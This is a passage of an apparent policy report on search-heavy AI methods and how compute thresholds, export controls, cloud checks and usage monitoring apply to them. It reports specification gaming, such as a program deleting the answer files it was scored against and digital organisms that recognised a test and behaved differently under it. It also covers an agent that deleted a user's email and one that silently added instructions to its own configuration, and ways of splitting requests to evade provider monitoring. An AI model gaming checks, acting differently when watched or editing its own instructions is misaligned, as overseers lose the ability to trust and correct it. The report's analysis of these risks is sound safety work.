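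Predictions become less reliable when a search tries many candidates and keeps the highest scores. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one candidate in 10,000 has some rare property, and that a program flags all of these but also 1% of the rest. Out of a million candidates, it would flag 100 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. About 99% of the flagged candidates would be false positives, and only physical tests could identify the real ones.

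A search may also favour candidates that exploit errors in the program that scores them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a project to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a well-tested physics model. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space, which is impossible but scored very well. The physicists corrected the model, but ended the collaboration after the search found another way to violate physical law.

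Critics of the toxic-molecule experiment stressed how far it was from a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory was impossible in practice. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment as a wake-up call, but note that an attacker would find traditional chemical weapons easier to make than new ones and that the international ban covers both. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University warned, however, that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

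Laboratory time is an even bigger limit in biology. FunSearch needed about a million samples to find its cap set. If each sample had needed a laboratory test, the search would have taken more than 2,700 years at one test a day, and almost three years at 1,000 tests a day. But some of the newer agents needed no more than 20 evaluations on tasks that were easy to simulate, and 20 week-long laboratory tests would take less than five months. How much laboratory time limits a search therefore depends on how much the agent can learn without laboratory tests.

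The need for laboratory and animal experiments may become a weaker limit. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a policy paper, warns that models trained on biological data increasingly predict results that once required such experiments. Automation could also make the experiments easier. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, says that automated laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research, but predicts that they will spread and reduce the need for hands-on expertise. Somebody would still have to obtain the materials and equipment, which chip controls don't cover but other controls can.

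### Persuasion and long-term plans

The only way to find out whether a message persuades people is to show it to them. AISI's study of persuasive chatbots relied on large-scale experiments. A group without an audience could use language models to stand in for voters, which would be much cheaper, but the search might find arguments that work only on language models. A company with millions of users can test variations of a message on them every day. It would need few extra chips, and it might never call this a search for persuasive power, because it would be measuring sales or time spent on its app.

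Long-term planning is hard to score because the results arrive late, so nobody can run a five-year plan a thousand times and keep the best version. Some long tasks can be divided into milestones, as The Last Ones is, but only if someone knows the milestones in advance. Simulations are faster, but a search can exploit their errors. When Karl Sims evolved virtual swimmers in the 1990s, some gained impossible speed by twitching small body parts, because the simulator miscalculated fast movements. A plan evolved against a simulated government or economy could fail in reality for the same reason.

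The results of AISI's general tests only partly support this. Extra tokens helped little on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which another language model grades the responses using doctors' criteria. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But extra tokens did help on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools. In one version of that test, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. This feedback made a large difference, but nobody could give it on a question whose answer is unknown.

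### When selection produces something nobody wanted

Because selection keeps whatever scores well, a bad evaluator can make even an innocent search hazardous. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 examples from researchers who work with digital evolution:

- Sims wanted creatures that could walk quickly. Evolution produced tall, rigid ones that fell over, which gave them a high average speed over the ten-second test.
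- A system for repairing software scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which it and its competitors all received perfect scores.
- A search for a way to stop aircraft as they landed on a ship found forces so large that the simulator's number overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.
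- An evolved player of the Atari game Q*bert found a bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers hadn't known about it.

In the most worrying case, programs behaved differently during a test. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiment on complex features, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while, then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

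Ofria then made the test inputs look like those of the normal environment. This failed too, because the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

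These organisms were simple programs with no understanding of the test, yet selection alone produced behaviour that would look like deliberate deception in a person. If a developer discards every candidate that fails a safety test, the survivors may include unsafe candidates that pass it as well as safe ones. The more candidates the search produces, the more chances there are for an unsafe one to pass.

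We can't infer from the collection how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions and would have left out failures that nobody found surprising. They say that scores which reward the wrong thing are probably the most common source of surprise in the field. All the examples above were harmless, partly because the programs could affect little beyond their own experiments. The program that deleted the answer files could do so only because the researchers' system gave it access to them.

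### Creativity against control

The searches in those examples mostly had a goal, even if the score captured it badly. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is harder to control because its designer doesn't specify what it should produce. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents try to get. In ordinary training, the reward usually follows directly from what the designer wants, as when an image classifier is rewarded for accuracy, but in open-ended search it is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to interesting results.

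Biological evolution shows that a search process can produce agents whose goals differ from what it selects for. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet humans pursue food, sex and many other things that helped their ancestors reproduce. When circumstances changed, people kept these desires but found ways to satisfy them without serving their original function, such as by using birth control. A designer who wanted agents devoted to reproduction would therefore consider humans a failure.

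Ecoffet and colleagues see a possible benefit in an agent's goals differing from the ones its designers chose. Much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because humans don't devote themselves to spreading their genes. Most work on AI safety tries to prevent such differences, but an open-ended search that allows them might produce better values. It might also produce much worse ones, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which it will be.

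Limiting the dangers of open-ended search can be compared to managing a country's science. If scientists can study anything and share everything, they will make more discoveries, including some that help people build weapons. If a central agency decides what they study and whom they tell, it can prevent some of those discoveries but will also lose many useful ones. Evidence from biology on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged wildlife and failed to control the pest.

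One of their proposed research problems is whether a search can find good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. Filtering the results afterwards isn't enough if testing a candidate can itself do damage. They suggest practising on harmless versions of the problem, such as finding as many new robot behaviours as possible without the robot ever crashing into a wall.

### Are these risks special to open-ended systems?

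Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner and colleagues argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* that open-ended systems are unpredictable, trade control for creativity, can drift away from human values and produce results that are hard to trace. Such systems can also waste resources, change society faster than people can adapt, and force a choice among speed, novelty and safety.

Their argument about unpredictability starts from the novelty half of the definition of open-endedness. Since the surprises never run out, a safety test that covers today's artefacts may say little about next year's. Write h for the harm an artefact does. An observer with the knowledge available at time t expects harm of

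R_t(A) = E[h(A) | knowledge at time t]

and accepts artefact A if this is below a chosen limit. Certification fails if an early artefact is below the limit and a later one is above it.

A safety test could go out of date this way, but it won't necessarily, because an artefact can be hard to predict and still harmless, like a new strategy in Go. The other half of the definition is that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. This is a reason to prefer continuous monitoring to a single test before release, as Sheth and colleagues also recommend.

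They contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning, in which a fixed reward gives observers some idea of what a system will do. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because AlphaGo counts as open-ended by the definition they adopt, even though it learned from a fixed reward for winning. The Q*bert player also had a fixed score, and knowing that it would seek points didn't help anyone predict how it would get them. The table compares the main risks.

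| Risk | In systems with a fixed reward | What open-endedness can add |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed score | Common | The reward is an indirect guess, so errors are harder to recognise |
| Agents acquire unintended goals | Possible | Both the agents and their surroundings keep changing |
| A safety test goes out of date | Happens if training continues | There is no final version to test |
| Results are hard to trace | Sometimes | Small early accidents can change everything that follows |
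| Compute goes to waste | Common | Nobody knows when a useful result will appear, if ever |

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that partly adaptive systems share many of these risks in a weaker form, and their examples support this. The AI agent OpenClaw began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. In another case, it scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both failures came from agents with long memories and broad permissions, not from a search for novelty.

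Some risks of search also weaken the argument that it could bypass compute governance. For example, a search that uses a lot of compute but produces little costs more to run and is easier to notice. The claim that speed, novelty and safety can't all improve together has even weaker support. Sheth and colleagues cite an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's fast-growing library of add-ons. This shows that OpenClaw's security fell behind, but not that it was unavoidable.

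The risks that depend most on open-endedness apply mainly to systems such as POET and Tierra, which have so far produced nothing dangerous. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover have produced much stronger results, but both optimize a fixed score, and TTT-Discover is a form of reinforcement learning. Their most likely failures are familiar ones: a score that rewards the wrong thing, a candidate that behaves well only when tested, or a program with access to files it should not have.

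## What do compute thresholds count, and would they catch search-heavy methods?

The compute thresholds now in law would not catch a small search on an open-weight model. They might not catch a huge evolutionary run either, because some of the definitions assume that a powerful model learns from data. A model trained with a better method can cross the European threshold while staying below the American ones. Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter. That is a good answer to critics who call it a poor measure of risk, but it doesn't address dangerous systems the filter misses.

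### The rules

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All training before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Whoever puts a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run and later modifications | The developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Much the same as California | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
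| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training | Companies developing the model |

The EU law covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of society-wide harm. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A provider can argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

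An explanatory passage in the EU law counts all compute for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, contrasts this with the usual practice of counting only the final pretraining run.

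Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model that somebody else trained becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The guidelines also treat 10^23 FLOP, combined with an ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models, which it defines as general models trained on a broad data set. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer makes to an earlier model. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing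 catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that also depended on how much a developer had spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York act takes effect in January 2027.

President Biden's 2023 order was stricter about timing than any of these laws because it required companies to report training that was under way or planned. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no American rule has replaced its lower threshold for biological models.

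None of these rules comes with a settled way to count, and Heim and Koessler say that no standard method exists for measuring training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for resolving technical ambiguities. A small disagreement about counting rarely matters for ordinary training, but it could change the total for an evolutionary search a thousandfold.

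### Applying the rules to three kinds of search

The next table gives the likely result for an evolutionary run from scratch, a search on an open-weight model, and a new model trained with a better method. The two FLOP figures for the new model come from the earlier example, in which a model takes 10^26 FLOP today and compute requirements fall sixfold a year.

| Case | EU | California and New York | Revoked US order |
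|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution from scratch, 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Probably covered, if the result is general-purpose and goes on the EU market | Unclear | Unclear |
| Search on an open-weight model, about 10^19 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New model, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if trained mainly on biological sequences |
| New model, 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Covered only if trained mainly on biological sequences |

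#### Evolution from scratch

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifty times the American threshold, to evolve neural networks from random starting weights. Each generation contains 1,000 networks, and only one of them is an ancestor of the final winner. If the company counts only the winner's ancestors instead of every network, the total falls to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the European threshold.

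Counting the compute spent on every network, including the discarded ones, makes more sense because selection depends on comparing them, and the EU's broad wording supports this. But a developer could argue for leaving out the discarded networks by citing the common practice of excluding earlier test runs. It is also unclear whether to count the compute used to simulate the environment in which the networks evolve, which could be a large part of the total for a search like POET.

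The legal definitions are a bigger problem. A network that evolves in a simulated world has no "broad data set" to learn from, so California might not count it as a foundation model, however capable it became. It could still qualify as a general-purpose model in the EU, where the definition mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example. An evolved program with no weights, like those in Avida, might not count as a model at all.

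Both laws' compute thresholds also apply only to general models. The Commission's guidelines say that a model built only to play chess isn't general-purpose, and the same reasoning would exclude a system evolved only to break into networks, however much compute its developer used.

One company would run the whole search, so it would at least be clear who was responsible. Under EU law, though, that company might never have any duties if it kept the system to itself, because the duties depend on putting a model on the market. Some duties could begin earlier in California, which defines a developer to include anyone who has begun to train a frontier model. Whatever its legal status, a search this large would need enough chips for regulators to notice it.

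#### Search on an open-weight model

A run of TTT-Discover takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP with gpt-oss-120b. Most of this would plausibly count as training, because the method updates the model's weights. Memory evolution relies on written notes instead of weight updates, so American law wouldn't count any of its compute. The EU's phrase about enhancing capabilities might conceivably cover it, but this amount of compute is too small to affect whether a model crosses the threshold.

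Training gpt-oss-120b took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modified it would become a provider only after using more than 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as the search used. California adds the compute used for a modification to the original training compute, but adding the search's 2 × 10^19 FLOP leaves the total at about 2 × 10^24, a fiftieth of the state's threshold. Even the revoked order's threshold for biological models was 5,000 times higher than the search's compute.

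The person running the search therefore has no duty under any of these rules. OpenAI probably has some basic duties in Europe, such as publishing a summary of the training data, because it released the base model and the model's training compute was above 10^23 FLOP. But these duties wouldn't require OpenAI to look for dangers that someone else's search might bring out.

Under California's way of counting, a hobbyist who spends $500 fine-tuning another developer's open-weight model, itself trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, might count as having "trained" a frontier model, because the combined total is above the threshold. The text doesn't make this clear. Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning would have created a separate covered model only if it used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the Institute for Law and AI article.

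#### A better training method

When a more efficient new model is trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, all of the compute counts and the developer is obvious. The EU's rules apply and California's don't, even if the model is as dangerous as one that took 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also took less than 10^26 FLOP.

If search found the better method, the experiments behind it may have taken far more compute than the final run. A developer following the usual practice would leave those experiments out of the model's compute total. The EU's wording gives regulators some room to argue for counting them, but if the method improves many models, it is hard to say which model's total should include the search.

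Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, is a simpler way to get a low compute count. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that can be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the larger model.

### Ord on inference before and after release

Ord objects that thresholds were built for a period when developers improved AI mainly by scaling up pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that during that period, regulators could track the scarce resources that large pretraining runs needed and use scaling laws to roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

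Ord separates inference at deployment, where a finished model uses more compute to answer a request, from inference during training, where a developer has a model use a lot of compute on its answers and then uses those answers to train a better model. The two have quite different consequences for the law.

For inference at deployment, he cites an estimate that using ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^27. Since 10,000 is four factors of ten, the estimate implies a gain equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by anywhere from 3^4, or 81, to 10^4. At the low end, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold but just below the American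 one.

Ord adds that performance often stops improving after inference is scaled up by a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past the plateau takes substantial research. But someone who cares about only a few tasks can use an enormous amount of inference on each. TTT-Discover, for example, makes 25,600 attempts at a single problem. If Ord's lower rate held over that whole range, those attempts would raise gpt-oss-120b to the level of a model trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, on that problem alone. The experiments described earlier suggest that the rate usually doesn't hold that far.

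More inference per answer also limits how widely a powerful model can be used. If each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many requests. Ord therefore thinks stolen or freely released weights would matter somewhat less overall. The exception is misuse that needs only a few very good answers, such as help with a biological weapon. He also expects inference to spread across many smaller data centres, which would weaken export controls, data-centre monitoring and checks on cloud customers.

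Inference during training is easier to fit into existing law, because EU law counts it. Ord's main example of such inference is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. It improved by repeating two steps. First, a network searched through thousands of possible moves, which let it play better than it could without searching. Then a new version of the network learned to imitate those better choices without the search, and became the starting point for the next round.

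After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that earlier version. The final network played at a professional level even with search switched off, with a rating of 3,055, because the improvement from search had become part of its weights.

Nobody knows how far this would work for language models. Ord warns that it could plateau quickly or need a larger model at every step, and he took the lack of a public success by late 2025 as a reason for doubt. If it did work, a developer could make its best model much more capable without releasing it. The model would cross the European threshold, because this compute counts towards it, unlike compute used for inference at deployment. The law would still leave a gap, because the duties would begin only when the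 developer put the model on the EU market.

Ord would keep compute thresholds, because the most capable systems will probably still combine a lot of training with a lot of inference. He suggests testing models with as much inference as a determined user might apply, which the EU's code of practice already requires developers to consider. Another option is a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. gpt-oss-120b would exceed that threshold, but so would many harmless models, and the rule would be harder to apply. Regulators could also rely more on capability tests, which EU law allows and SB 53 doesn't.

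### What a single total leaves out

Epoch AI raised three related problems in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do.

Some FLOP add much more capability than others, which is a problem for compute thresholds. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on its high setting. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though OpenAI hasn't published the figure and o1 also uses more inference compute. Spending the same training compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

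The total may also leave out compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, do the same job as evaluators in an evolutionary search, so excluding them omits the compute for a part of the system that strongly affects the result.

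Compute thresholds can also miss what tools and scaffolds add to a deployed model's capability, because these add no training compute. In an extreme case, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only its scaffold, and its last agent scored more than twice as high as its first. A threshold would count both agents as the same model.

Epoch AI notes that better pretraining alone would be easy to handle, because regulators could lower the compute threshold from time to time. Correcting for several methods that interact in poorly understood ways is harder. For example, a rule could give reasoning training more weight than pretraining, but nobody knows what the weight should be.

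### The defence of a threshold as a filter

Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is a crude measure of risk. They argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A model above the threshold would go through tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The Institute for Law and AI article takes the same view and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold.

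A filter has to be cheap to apply and available early. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and cloud companies can help check it afterwards. Capability tests are more informative, but developers can't run them until the model exists. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts developers who couldn't afford the tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues against replacing thresholds with direct tests of dangerous capabilities, as some critics want, because start-ups would then have to run expensive tests on every new model.

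The defence is convincing about false alarms, because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer does some unnecessary testing and the regulator can then relax. It is much weaker about misses, because a dangerous model that stays below the threshold doesn't get the better tests that follow. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and want other rules to deal with them. Those other rules would be the only protection against a search on an open-weight model.

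Part of their argument is also out of date. In 2024 they recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and never more than about 14% in the large models they knew of. They also noted that many people fine-tune the same model, so constant remeasurement would be impractical. A year later, according to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it made Grok 4. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about half of the total. Constant remeasurement is still impractical, and the Commission's one-third rule is a reasonable way to handle that.

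Other measures also have weaknesses. Heim and Koessler consider combining compute with capability tests or the number of users, but the number of users is known only after release. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. It also wouldn't reflect a search that leaves the model's weights unchanged, so limiting it wouldn't help close this gap.

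### The dispute over 10^25

In 2026 the American debate turned to where to set the threshold. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

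Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked its 10^25 FLOP threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that rich companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

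Four days later, Anthropic disclosed information about the compute behind its 2026 models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's argument for the lower line. He said that a line at 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported SB 53 but described the 10^26 line in it as a starting point.

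McCandlish also said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. This is some evidence that the company didn't choose the threshold to burden its rivals, though it depends on Anthropic's own view of its efficiency.

Sacks has a point if we consider only compute. A thousand H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a year, which would cost around $18 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that. Heim and Koessler had also warned that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as chips and methods improve.

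But the framework's other test addresses most of his objection, if the bill keeps it. The rules would apply to a company with little revenue only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language, but said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law.

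Most safety advocates who criticized the bill worried about how it would treat models above the threshold. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, before it could block the model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

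Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the companies' outside evaluators could certify themselves. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws and that it was probably time to reconsider how much harm a model must threaten before the government can act. The bill would therefore have made it hard to act against any of the models it covered, even though it covered more of them than California does.

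Against search-heavy methods, a lower threshold helps most when the result is a new model trained by better methods. At the sixfold pace, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP keeps the same capability covered for about 15 months longer. However, a revenue or spending test exempts the small and obscure groups that the bypass argument is about. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch a search on an open-weight model isn't practical, because a threshold of 10^19 FLOP would apply to anyone who ran a single H100 for about nine hours.

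## Which other controls still apply to search-heavy methods?

Several other controls apply to searches that compute thresholds miss, but most of them put duties on chip makers, cloud companies or the largest AI developers. These controls work well against evolution from scratch, which needs an enormous number of chips, and could cover much of the search for better training methods, which happens mostly inside big companies. Stopping someone from running a search on a downloaded model is much harder. The best chance to prevent it is when the developer decides whether to release the weights. Once the weights are released, defenders mostly have to fix whatever the search might exploit.

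### Export controls on chips

American export controls restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. They apply regardless of what the buyer plans to compute, so a company can't avoid them by evolving a network instead of training one in the usual way.

They are a serious obstacle to evolution from scratch. The run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP imagined in the previous section would occupy 500,000 H100s for a year. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that is nearly all the computing power in xAI's two Colossus data centres at the end of 2025. Nobody is likely to smuggle that many chips unnoticed.

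Smaller projects could more easily rely on smuggled chips. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, and chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so a smuggler would need to divert only one chip in 2,000.

Congress was investigating this kind of diversion in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly reaching China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026). The Senate Banking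 Committee planned to question the commerce secretary on 17 December.

Better records might stop a shipment of 10,000 chips, but they would not stop a TTT-Discover run, which takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 18 hours on one H100. Some similar searches fit on a workstation graphics card. Export controls affect these searches only indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese companies to train the open-weight models that the searches start from.

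The leading American laboratories also affect how good those models are. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

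### How much compute do the leading laboratories have?

A government could put inspectors in the five AI laboratories with the most compute and still leave most of the world's AI chips unsupervised. Epoch AI, which measures chips in H100 equivalents, warns that its estimates for individual laboratories are tentative.

| Developer | H100 equivalents available at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
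| Anthropic | probably over 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | roughly half of Meta's total of up to 2.3 million |
| Whole world, in operation | about 16 million |

The world total is based on the assumption that chips come into use about three months after sale. If the delay is six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the laboratories' share rises. Epoch AI still concludes that the five laboratories probably had less than half of the total.

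If they had exactly half, the rest of the world would have eight million H100 equivalents. At the rate used in this comparison, those could perform about 8 × 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for 800 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. But those chips are scattered and mostly in use. Some run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Others are used for generating video, for biology or for running open-weight models.

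A few very large companies still own much of this compute. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and about half of Google's goes to its cloud business, which includes selling access to its own models. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from cloud companies about the chips outside the laboratories.

The laboratories' share of the world's AI compute is also growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Supervising the laboratories would then cover most large projects, but the small share left outside them would still be far more compute than a search on an open-weight model needs.

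These records would need to cover the users of chips as well as their owners. In 2026, for instance, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

Someone who rents chips from a cloud company doesn't need to buy or smuggle them, so governments have considered requiring these companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and to report unusually large jobs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

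How much such a check would catch depends mainly on the size of the bill. The costs in the table are based on a price of $2 per chip-hour, except for the TTT-Discover run, where the figure is the approximate cost the researchers reported.

| Job | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Evolution from scratch with 5 × 10^27 FLOP | $9 billion |
| Training a model with 10^26 FLOP | $175 million |
| Training a model with 10^23 FLOP | $175,000 |
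| TTT-Discover on one problem | $500 |

A cloud company would know a great deal about a customer who spent $175 million, but it has thousands of ordinary customers who spend $500. Lowering the reporting limit far enough to include them would produce so many reports about harmless work that the few dangerous searches would be hard to find. It would also expose the private computing of small businesses and researchers.

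If a reporting rule covers only "training", a cloud company might not report a large search that runs a finished model millions of times. Tools that recognise training by its pattern of computation may also miss an evolutionary run, because its processors exchange little data. A rule that covered all very large jobs, whatever they computed, would avoid both problems.

Customer checks don't apply to a developer that owns its chips. They also don't help much if a customer splits a job between several cloud companies in different countries, unless those companies share information.

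### Monitoring how customers use a model

A company that sells access to a model can scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, refuse a request, or close an account. These controls apply to search that uses a closed model, because every new candidate requires a call to the company's servers.

A long search may produce a recognisable pattern of thousands of similar requests, each containing an earlier program, its score and an instruction to improve it. TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts on one problem used nearly 500 million tokens. A company receiving such requests would notice that volume, but many legitimate software projects produce similar patterns.

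The requests reveal less when someone splits the work between models. Jiang and colleagues had the small open model Qwen3-8B suggest changes and a stronger model write the programs. Someone with harmful intentions could likewise keep the overall goal on a private computer and ask a monitored model only for innocent-looking pieces of code. Newer search systems also need fewer calls. AgenticEvolve could match some of OpenEvolve's results with 20 or fewer evaluations, so its calls would be harder to detect by volume.

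Anthropic doesn't seem to think its filters are good enough for its newest models. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until the filters improved.

Developers can't monitor how a downloaded model is used, because they never receive the requests. Monitoring is also a weak check on a company's own searches. When OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, it was both the supplier and the user of the model, so only an outsider with access to its internal systems could have monitored the search independently.

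### Releasing weights, and what the model learned

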